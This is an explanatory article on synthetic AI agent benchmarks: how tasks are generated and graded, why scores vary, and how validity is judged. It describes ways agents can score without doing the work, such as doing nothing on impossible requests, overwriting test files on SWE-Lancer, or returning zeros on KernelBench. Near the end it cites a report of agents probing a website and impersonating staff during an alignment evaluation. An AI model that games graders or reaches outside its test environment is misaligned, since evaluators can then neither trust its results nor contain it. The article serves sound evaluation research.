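# Synthetic benchmarks for AI agents: what their scores show and how they are gamed

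## Synthetic agent benchmarks and the claims made from their scores

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works through a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search function or a code editor, reads the result and chooses its next action. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare systems. Many agent benchmarks are synthetic, meaning that researchers wrote or generated the tasks for the test instead of taking them from real work. Developers, buyers and governments nonetheless treat the scores as evidence of whether an agent can do real work, such as staffing a help desk or repairing software, and whether it can act on its own enough to need safeguards. How well a score supports these conclusions depends on how the test produced it.

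### One task, from request to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in an imaginary shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot do both. Davis wants to know how much each option would save and will choose the one that saves more. A second language model plays Davis from written instructions that the agent never sees.

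The model under test works inside a harness (sometimes called a "scaffold"), the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. Here the harness supplies the shop's policy and 15 tools for reading and changing the order database. The agent should look up the order, tell Davis the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64, get confirmation and book the return of the bottle. A grader then turns the outcome into a score. In τ-bench, the grader is a program that checks whether the final database is identical to the one correct end state and whether the agent's messages contain both figures. The task earns 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The shop's 115 tasks form a task suite, and the score people quote is the average over the suite.

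That score depends on both the model and the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests for AI, reports an extreme case in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In one game-like environment, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with only a short general prompt and 97.1% inside a specially engineered harness. In another environment, it scored 0.0% both ways.

An agent can also pass after breaking the shop's policy. If it books the return without asking Davis to confirm, as the policy requires, the program still gives it a 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that a pass may be necessary for success but is not sufficient.

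### Synthetic tasks, deterministic environments and automatic grading

People often confuse three properties of agent tests. "Synthetic" describes where the tasks come from. An environment is deterministic if the same actions from the same starting state always give the same result. Grading is automatic if a program, sometimes using a language model, scores the run without human judgment. A test can have any of these properties without the others, as three other well-known tests illustrate.

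*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 code changes selected from about 90,000 in 12 open-source Python projects, each of which resolved a real problem report and came with usable tests. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives agents 812 tasks to carry out on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on invented turn-based games on a coloured grid, without telling them the goal.

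| Test | Tasks | Environment | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Synthetic: hand-written requests, generated shop and airline data | Deterministic database, random simulated customer | Program compares the final database and looks for required facts |
| WebArena | Synthetic: hand-written templates, with site content copied from real sites | Deterministic, with a reset to a fixed start | Programs, plus a language model for some free-form answers |
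| SWE-bench | Real problem reports | Fixed snapshot of the code | The projects' own software tests |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Synthetic: invented games | Replays recorded actions exactly | Program compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline |

A benchmark can use automatic grading without using synthetic tasks. SWE-bench, for example, uses real tasks and grades the results with software tests, so a fault in those tests is evidence about automatic grading, not about synthetic tasks. GDPval, a benchmark from the AI company OpenAI, instead has domain experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results.

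An agent's score can vary between runs even in a deterministic environment, because a language model usually picks its words, and therefore its actions, partly at random. Yao and colleagues ran each task several times to measure this. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts was only about 25%, which may be the more important figure for a help desk.

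### From a passed test to useful work

A test run can lead to three increasingly strong claims: the agent passed these tasks, it can do tasks of this kind, and it will do this work in use. Educational testing has long dealt with the same sequence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing people, describes the measurement theorist Michael Kane's version. Testers score a performance, take the score to represent performance in the test setting, infer real-life performance from that, and use the result to justify a decision. Each step is an inference that may fail.

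Even the claim that an agent passed or failed these tasks depends on the grader being right and the tasks having a right answer. τ-bench has been revised since 2024 but still contains unsolvable tasks, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test.

The claim about "tasks of this kind" treats the suite as a sample. If the suite has n tasks, and rᵢ is 1 when the agent passes task i and 0 when it fails, the score is (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n. The claim is about the average the agent would reach over the whole population of tasks from which the n came. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify inferring this average from the score. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them for the observed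 average to be close to the true one. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, calls the two averages "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and warns that two models may differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second.

Agent suites often fall short of the independent random sampling that a standard margin of error assumes. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, on which GPT-4o scored about 35%. If those tasks were a random sample and the agent attempted each once, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. But researchers wrote the tasks by hand, so the uncertainty about performance on airline requests in general is harder to state. WebArena has 812 tasks, but they come from only 241 templates. In one template, the agent has to create an account on one site that matches the user's account on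 another, and only the two sites vary. Tasks that share a template tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of independent tasks.

The claim that an agent "will do this work in use" needs further assumptions, because the system and its surroundings change along with the tasks. A shop that adopts the agent brings its own tools, policy and customers, and may use a different harness or have an employee approve each refund. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two sound studies can be chained together only if the first study's conclusion matches the second's starting point in system, cases, conditions, outcome and period, or if evidence shows that any difference does not matter. For example, one study might test a model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while another tests lawyers reviewing memos from a search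 tool. Both concern "legal reasoning", but the result of one may not be usable as a premise for the other.

Reynolds's example of the consequences comes from legal research software. Vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented statements) on the grounds that they drew on retrieved documents. An independent evaluation later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. The vendors had inferred the tools' behaviour in use from their design, without measuring it.

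### Content, criterion, predictive and construct validity

Measurement specialists call a claim based on a test score valid to the degree that evidence supports it. Validity is therefore a property of the claim and not of the test alone. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that solves mathematics olympiad problems. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning, because the second claim goes further beyond what was observed. Measurement specialists distinguish several kinds of validity, each tied to a different sort of evidence.

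Content validity is how fully the tasks cover the work that the claim is about. τ-bench's shop tasks include cancellations, returns, exchanges and changes of address, but leave out customers who have not made up their minds. The grading program needs a single correct end state, so Yao and colleagues reworded each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with classifications of human occupations and skills, and found that the benchmarks concentrate outside the areas where most labour and economic value lie. Benchmarks can also omit the subject of a safety claim entirely. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

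Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an independent measure of the same thing. For a benchmark of help-desk agents, supervisors could grade real conversations handled by several agents, and researchers could check whether the benchmark ranks the agents in the same order as the supervisors' grades.

Predictive validity is criterion validity where the outcome comes after the test. A benchmark score from before deployment would have predictive validity if it predicted, for instance, the share of cases that staff later had to reopen. Of the four kinds of validity, this one bears most directly on the claim that an agent will do the work once deployed. It is also the slowest to establish, because someone has to deploy the agent and keep records.

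Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure, when that ability, such as rule-following or planning, cannot be observed directly. The agent that skips Davis's confirmation still passes, which is evidence that τ-bench is not a pure measure of rule-following. Some writers use "construct validity" as the umbrella term for all four kinds of validity, but Salaudeen and colleagues keep it separate.

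One check on construct validity is whether tests of the same ability agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of one capability, such as reasoning, often agreed as closely with benchmarks of other capabilities as with each other. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Weak agreement does not prove a test invalid, because two tests may rest on different but defensible ideas of safety. The method also applies to agent benchmarks, but the figures may not, because all 56 benchmarks consisted of single questions and answers.

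### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark builders often skip such checks. The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues. *Measuring what Matters* searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

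Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a real difference or chance. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but even an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want could count as evidence.

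These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The search also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The sample includes agent tests, such as a mock shopping site with requests from real people, but the figures describe language-model benchmarks in general. The statistical failing is the one that most clearly applies to agent benchmarks, since they are often small and results vary between runs.

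### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model and to announce progress. If a score is wrong, they train towards the wrong target, which Salaudeen and colleagues compare to teaching to the test. OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had checked, a standard benchmark in model launches. The company later stopped reporting scores on it, arguing in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development.

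Buyers rarely run the tests themselves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice on draft guidance, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. It also cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. When a shop buys an agent based on a misleading score, the consequences are mistaken refunds, lost customers and wasted staff time.

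For safety evaluators, a score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Many of the SWE-bench Verified tests turned out to reject correct work. Such errors make a model look further from a risk threshold than it is, so safeguards may come late. A score that is too high can also do harm, by leading to needless restrictions and drawing attention away from other risks. Government evaluators treat agents as a harder case than question-answering models. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of these evaluators, left agent tests out of its guidance on automated evaluation, partly because the design of the harness and the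 sealed-off test computer raises separate questions.

The EU AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Commission's research centre, cites several provisions that do this, including Article 51 and Annex XIII. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk have heavier duties. An understated score could let a risky model's developer avoid those duties, and an overstated one could impose them on a company whose model does not warrant them.

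## How a task is generated, run and graded

Several programs together produce the score that developers, buyers and regulators rely on, and each can introduce errors. A small invented example shows where those errors can arise.

### An invented suite of 200 office tasks

Suppose a company wants to test AI office assistants. Its engineers build a mock office with a shared folder of documents and expense claims, and twelve employees who each have a calendar and a mailbox. They then write 20 templates, which are tasks with blanks, such as "Move my [meeting] with [colleague] to the first time on [day] when everyone invited is free, and email them the new time." Other templates deal with expense claims, room bookings and misfiled documents.

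A program called the generator fills in the blanks in each template. It starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed and the same version of the generator always produce the same task. With seed 4127, the meeting template might produce a 45-minute budget review on Thursday with a colleague named Rosa Lind and three other guests. The generator also fills the five people's calendars with other appointments. Each concrete task is called an instance, and ten seeds for each of the 20 templates give 200 instances.

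The generator saves a starting state and an expected final state with each request. The starting state is the full content of the calendars, mailboxes and folder, plus a date for the office clock so that "Thursday" refers to a specific day. The expected final state, which the agent never sees, comes from a solver, a short program that reads the calendars directly and finds that 14:15 is the first time when all five people are free.

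τ-bench, the customer-service test described above, used a generator only in part. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write code that produced the customers and orders, but they wrote the requests by hand. To find ambiguous ones, they ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent and inspected the tasks that it rarely or never solved. A solver can do some of this work in the office suite, because the generator can discard any instance that has two acceptable answers. It will catch only the ambiguities that its programmers thought of.

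When a run begins, the harness loads the starting state and gives the agent the request and tools for reading calendars, moving events, searching the folder and sending email. In this example, it also limits the run to 50 steps and ten minutes. At each step, the model reads the transcript so far and writes a message or a tool call. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the transcript. A successful agent reads the five calendars, moves the budget review to 14:15, emails the guests and stops.

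The grader then compares the office with the expected final state. The calendars must match exactly, so an agent that also deletes someone's dentist appointment fails. Each guest must have a new email that contains "14:15". As in τ-bench, a task scores 1 only if both checks succeed, and the agent's overall score is the average over the suite.

### What a deterministic environment leaves to chance

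Because the mock office is deterministic, a developer can replay the recorded actions of a failed run and find the one that went wrong. If two runs of the same task end differently, the cause is either the model or the computers that run the test.

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how this randomness affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has real tasks and automatic grading. The study tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

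The variation persisted at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in the same harness. Servers round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In two runs of a task from the web framework Django, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and passed.

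Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being tested. In one harness, the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. A tester who chooses zero to make results repeatable may get a weaker agent whose scores vary just as much.

An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers at the AI company Anthropic used Terminal-Bench 2.0, an automatically graded test of command-line work. They kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the memory and processor limits. Scores were 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources barely changed the score, because it mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway.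 Above that level, agents began to succeed with approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out.

In one of the statistics tasks, for example, some models first install standard data-science packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore determines which approach passes. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the usual memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

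Time limits create a similar problem. If the company's model service is slow at busy hours, an agent with ten minutes completes fewer steps. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day but did not measure the effect formally. The office suite could drop the ten-minute limit and keep the 50-step one, but it would then ignore speed, which some users care about. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used Anthropic's method to set its limits, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the score. It reports fewer timeouts than version 3.0.

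### When the grader is wrong

Fixing the seed does not prevent grading errors. If an agent moves the budget review correctly and emails the guests about "2:15 pm", a grader that looks for "14:15" rejects the correct result, which is a false fail. Another agent might move the review correctly but write, "14:15 did not work, so I will suggest another time." The grader accepts this result, a false pass, because the email contains "14:15" even though it misinforms the guests.

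Let p be the share of tasks that the agent really completes. The grader accepts most of these and also a few of the others:

observed score = p × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − p) × false-pass rate

Suppose the agent completes 120 of the 200 tasks, so p is 0.60. Suppose also that the grader rejects 10% of correct results and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The grader then rejects 12 of the 120 successes, which leaves 108, and accepts 4 of the 80 failures. The agent scores 112 out of 200, or 0.56.

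With these error rates, the formula simplifies to 0.05 + 0.85p. A perfect agent would score 90%, and an agent that never succeeded would score 5%. A true gap of 10 points between two agents would shrink to 8.5. The errors raise the scores of agents that complete fewer than a third of the tasks and lower the scores of those that complete more, so false fails matter more as agents improve. An agent that completes 20% of the tasks would score 2 points too high, and one that completes 90% would score 8.5 points too low.

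A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true pass rate from the measured one: (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.60. To find the error rates, someone has to re-grade samples of accepted and rejected results by hand. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for every agent, which they may not be. If one model usually writes "14:15" and another "2:15 pm", a grader that accepts only the first format will wrongly fail only the second model, which may then rank lower even though both do the job equally well.

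### How much 200 tasks can show

Even with a perfect grader, the score would be uncertain, because the 200 tasks are only a sample of the office work the company cares about. The standard error is the typical distance between the average on a random sample and the average over the whole population. For a score p on n independent tasks, each attempted once, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a score of 0.56 on 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. Using 2,000 tasks would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points, but the faulty grader would still take off 4 points, because its error doesn't depend on the sample size.

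The 200 instances come from only 20 templates, however, so their results are not independent. If an agent always passed or failed all ten instances of a template, the suite would provide only 20 independent results, and the standard error would be about 11 points. More plausibly, results within a template are only partly correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, the standard error is nearly 7 points, about twice what it would be if all 200 results were independent.

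A generator can easily produce a million instances, but with the same 20 templates and the same correlation, the standard error would never fall below about 6 points. More seeds are enough if the claim concerns only these 20 kinds of request. A claim about office work in general needs more templates, which people have to write.

Running the same tasks again has a similar limit. Setting the templates aside, imagine that the agent always solves 72 of the 200 tasks, never solves 32, and solves each of the other 96 half the time. Its expected score is 0.60. Some of the uncertainty comes from luck on the 96 unpredictable tasks, and repeated runs average this out. The rest comes from which 200 tasks happen to be in the suite, and no number of repeats can affect it. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i, and it attempts each of the n tasks k times, then:

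variance of the score = [variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k] / n

In this example, with one run per task (k = 1), both parts equal 0.12 and the standard error is 3.5 points. Ten runs of each task lower it to 2.6 points, and no number of runs would lower it below 2.4. If the company instead spent the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different tasks, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Repeating the tasks measures more precisely how the agent does on these 200 tasks, but not how it would do on an employee's next request.

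The invented mix of predictable and unpredictable tasks is plausible. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports five repeats of one setup on 32 test points. The agent passed the automatic checks every time on 15 points, never on one, and in some runs but not others on the remaining 16.

Repeated runs are more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a new version of an agent beats the old one on the same tasks. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the standard deviation between runs of the same setup was typically 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, a developer needs about 9 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points, and 36 for 1 point. Published comparisons often use a single run. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the test setups are documented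 and match.

### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure reliability. Two figures with confusingly similar names are in common use. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task that an agent solves 80% of the time, four runs give:

pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.998

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

So the same agent looks almost perfect by one measure and unreliable by the other. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer might with code. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a bad attempt may be hard to undo.

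You can't calculate pass@4 or pass^4 from the average score alone, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the office agent had a 60% chance on every task, its pass@4 would be 97% and its pass^4 would be 13%. With the mix of 72 certain, 96 unpredictable and 32 hopeless tasks, the average is still 60%, but pass@4 is 81% and pass^4 is 39%. Real agents show the same pattern. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88% at least once and less than 1% in all five.

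An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on working business software and gives partial credit. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Doubao, another model, did consistently badly, scoring 0.10 in all three of its runs.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

An agent can also be perfectly consistent and score well while being useless. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ends every conversation immediately, without reading a record or answering the customer. It passes 6% of τ-bench's shop tasks and 38% of its airline tasks, where GPT-4o passes 35%.

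The do-nothing agent succeeds because some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees the rule and refuses, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. For many of these tasks the grader also requires no particular words in the reply, so an agent that says nothing passes. Because the do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, its pass^k is also 38% for any k, and a test of reliability would not expose it. On these tasks, τ-bench's final-state check gives the same result for an agent that understood the task and one that did nothing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) nevertheless describes the check as a rigorous, deterministic criterion that captures whether the agent understood the task.

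The airline scale therefore effectively starts at 38%, and an agent scoring 35% did worse than one that left the database alone. Airline scores are not necessarily 38 points too high, however, because a capable agent that refuses for the right reason earns its pass.

Zhu and colleagues found the flaw while building the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who make or use agent tests. The checklist separates two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader accepts a result if and only if the agent completed the task. The grader-error formula covers only outcome validity. Even with a perfect grader, a task would lack task validity if the agent could open a file containing the answer.

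The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting errors in measured performance at up to 100% in relative terms. That is a worst case, and the measured effects varied widely:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Grader accepts inaction on impossible requests | Do-nothing agent scores 38% |
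| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Generated test inputs miss many cases | Share of correct programs overstated by about 31 points |
| OSWorld (computer use), browser tasks | Live websites changed after release | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked language-model grader | Scores overstated by 1.4–5.2% |

SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, is also among the ten. An agent could score 100% on it by overwriting the test files, without doing any of the work.

 

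Zhu and colleagues chose the ten tests from open-source ones that leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won awards, looking for variety in the abilities tested. Because this was not a random sample, the results show only that serious flaws occur in prominent tests, not how common they are among agent benchmarks in general. Later versions may have fixed some of these flaws.

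Even when someone has counted a benchmark's grading mistakes, their effect on scores is hard to estimate. BIRD, another of the ten, asks agents to turn plain-language questions into database queries. A check of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. Zhu and colleagues treat this as the chance that any verdict, pass or fail, is wrong, and so lower the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69%. But if correct queries fail 11.65% of the time and incorrect queries pass 11.65% of the time, the grader-error formula raises the estimate to about 82%. An upward correction seems more plausible, because a correct query will usually fail against a wrong reference answer, while an incorrect query will pass only if it happens to give the same wrong result.

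### OpenAI's two audits of coding tests

OpenAI has examined the grading of two coding tests in more detail, both with real tasks and automatic grading.

The first audit covered 138 problems, or 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI picked them because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, so they are where unfair grading is most likely to turn up. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had faults in the tests or the problem description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

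The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. Even 16.4% is well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although the audit and Epoch AI may have counted different things as errors.

Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One problem from the code-checking tool Pylint is to add a feature that reads type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution with a different function name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. The description of a problem from the mathematics library SymPy covers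 one bug, but the original programmer fixed three bugs together, and the tests cover all three.

Choosing problems that a model often fails helps to find false fails but tends to miss false passes. If a test is too lenient, wrong solutions pass, so the problem looks easy and never enters the sample. Zhu and colleagues describe one such test in SWE-bench Verified, from the plotting library Seaborn. It checks how a function handles missing data only when both columns have gaps in the same rows, so an incorrect fix that cleans each column separately passes. They also cite earlier work that found agents passed about 5% of the tasks without resolving the problem.

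The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4%, this figure describes the whole public set, though it leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

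An agent can still pass some "broken" tasks. The best score on the public set had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution. Some have lenient tests, the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, an agent may guess the hidden requirement or know it from contaminated training data.

Datacurve, which makes a competing test and stood to gain from an unflattering result, tried to measure both kinds of grader error. It used a language model to re-grade attempts by ten model setups on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat reported that the official grader had accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. By the grader-error formula, an agent that truly solved 60% of the tasks would then score 49%, and a perfect agent would score 76%. One model has scored 80.3%, so these rates cannot hold for every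 model on the full public set. The sample was small, the language model may have misjudged some solutions, and newer models may be better at meeting unstated requirements.

### Flaws that generated tasks avoid and flaws that they repeat

Many of the faults in the coding tests arose because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, long before anyone used them to grade an AI model. A generated task avoids this mismatch. In the office suite, the request, the calendars and the expected answer all come from the same set of values, so the grader checks the same meeting that the request describes. The office also does not change after release, whereas changes to live websites broke 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks.

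A mistake in a template can spoil every task generated from it, whereas a mistake in a task written by hand usually spoils only that task. Suppose the solver treats the lunch hour as free time, but the office policy that the agent reads forbids meetings at lunch. Whenever the first gap falls at lunch, the grader rejects an agent that follows the policy. If this happens in all ten instances of the meeting template, that agent loses 5 points. A mistake in code shared between templates can affect even more tasks. If 12 of the 20 templates require an email with a time in it, a grader that accepts times only in the form "14:15" puts 120 tasks at risk.

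The do-nothing problem can spread in the same way. If three templates contain only requests the agent should refuse, and the grader checks only that nothing has changed, an agent that does nothing scores 15%, no matter how many seeds are added.

KernelBench shows how generated tests can all miss the same error. Its grader runs each program on random inputs and compares the output with that of a correct program. The inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout, so a program that fails on other shapes can pass every time. For some tasks, even the values don't affect the correct output. For example, one function subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If all the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, so a program that always returns zero passes every test.

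Reviewers can find repeated faults more easily by checking one instance of each template, and correcting a template corrects all its instances. If the company checks 20 of its 200 office tasks at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of missing a given template entirely. Checking one instance of each template also takes 20 checks, but it covers every template. One instance per template is a minimum, because some faults appear only with certain seeds, such as a seed that gives two employees the same name.

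Zhu and colleagues recommend two automatic checks that suit generated tasks well. Running an agent that does nothing shows how many points can be scored without doing any work. Running a solver with the same tools as the agent shows whether each task is possible and whether the grader accepts a correct result. The solver check misses any error that is also in the grader. If the same programmer wrote both and forgot about lunch, the grader will accept all ten of the solver's wrong answers, and only someone who reads the request and the office policy will notice.

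## What fixed, generated tasks show about real work

Nobody needed a generated task done, so it differs from real work even with a perfect grader. Much of the difference is deliberate, because testers who control every detail of a task can learn things they couldn't see in real work.

### What controlled tasks do well

In the invented office, the solver supplies an exact answer, so nobody has to judge whether the agent chose well. The generator can also vary the difficulty by writing the same request with three, six, or twelve guests, which lets the tester see where the agent begins to fail. Real meetings with twelve guests tend to differ from small ones in other ways, such as longer email threads and more last-minute changes, so a tester who used them would not know which difference caused the failures.

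Fixed seeds let the tester change one factor at a time. Suppose the company wants to know whether irrelevant email distracts its agent. It runs the 200 tasks twice, once with tidy mailboxes and once with 40 unrelated messages in each, and the agent passes 130 and then 110. If these were two separate samples of 200 tasks, the 10-point drop would have a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points, so it could almost be chance. Because the tasks are the same, the company can count the ones whose result changed. If 26 went from pass to fail and 6 from fail to pass, then:

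standard error = √(26 + 6 − 20²/200) / 200 ≈ 2.7 points

The margin of error falls to about 5 points, and the company has good evidence that clutter hurts. (This ignores the similarity between tasks from the same template, which would widen both margins.)

A simulated office is also easy to reset. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on synthetic tasks modelled on how businesses use Zapier, a service that connects software products. Each task sets up a small simulated company with its own customer records and inbox, and a program grades the result. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists more than 600 held-out tasks, which developers do not see in advance, and 47 simulated apps. Anyone who ran these tasks in real companies would have to restore the companies' records after every run.

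The same reset allows safe tests of harmful actions. A tester can plant a forged expense claim, or give the agent permission to delete the whole shared folder, without risking real money or documents. The tests are safe only if the agent cannot reach anything outside them. According to an incident report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff in October 2026 during another organisation's alignment evaluation, which tests whether models behave as intended.

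### What follows from a pass and from a failure

If the office agent pays a forged expense claim, the company has firm evidence of a specific fault. That one payment disproves any assurance that the agent never pays forged claims, however many other tasks in the suite the agent passes.

The same failure is weak evidence that the agent cannot spot forgeries. The agent might succeed with clearer instructions, more time or, as in the ARC-AGI-3 example, a different harness. To support a claim that the agent cannot do this, a tester has to try the plausible remedies and show that it still fails.

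A pass is much stronger evidence of ability than of reliability, because one genuine success shows only that the agent can do the task under those conditions. If an agent that pays claims rejects a forged one in all of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. After 200 such runs, it might still pay as many as 15 of every 1,000 forged claims. This limit applies only to forgeries like those the generator produces, and a real fraudster can study the agent's refusals and change the forgery.

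A buyer who needs reliability learns most from an agent's failures, while a government evaluator looking for a dangerous ability learns most from its passes. Both need to confirm that the grader was right and that the agent did not take a shortcut.

### What the tasks usually leave out

A program can grade only against written rules, which limits what the tasks can contain. A real employee might write, "Can we talk about the budget soon?" and expect an assistant to know who "we" are and that "soon" means before the board meeting. The office suite instead gives the agent a named meeting, a guest list and a rule for choosing the time. Its tasks therefore test whether an agent can carry out a clear request, but not whether it can interpret a vague one.

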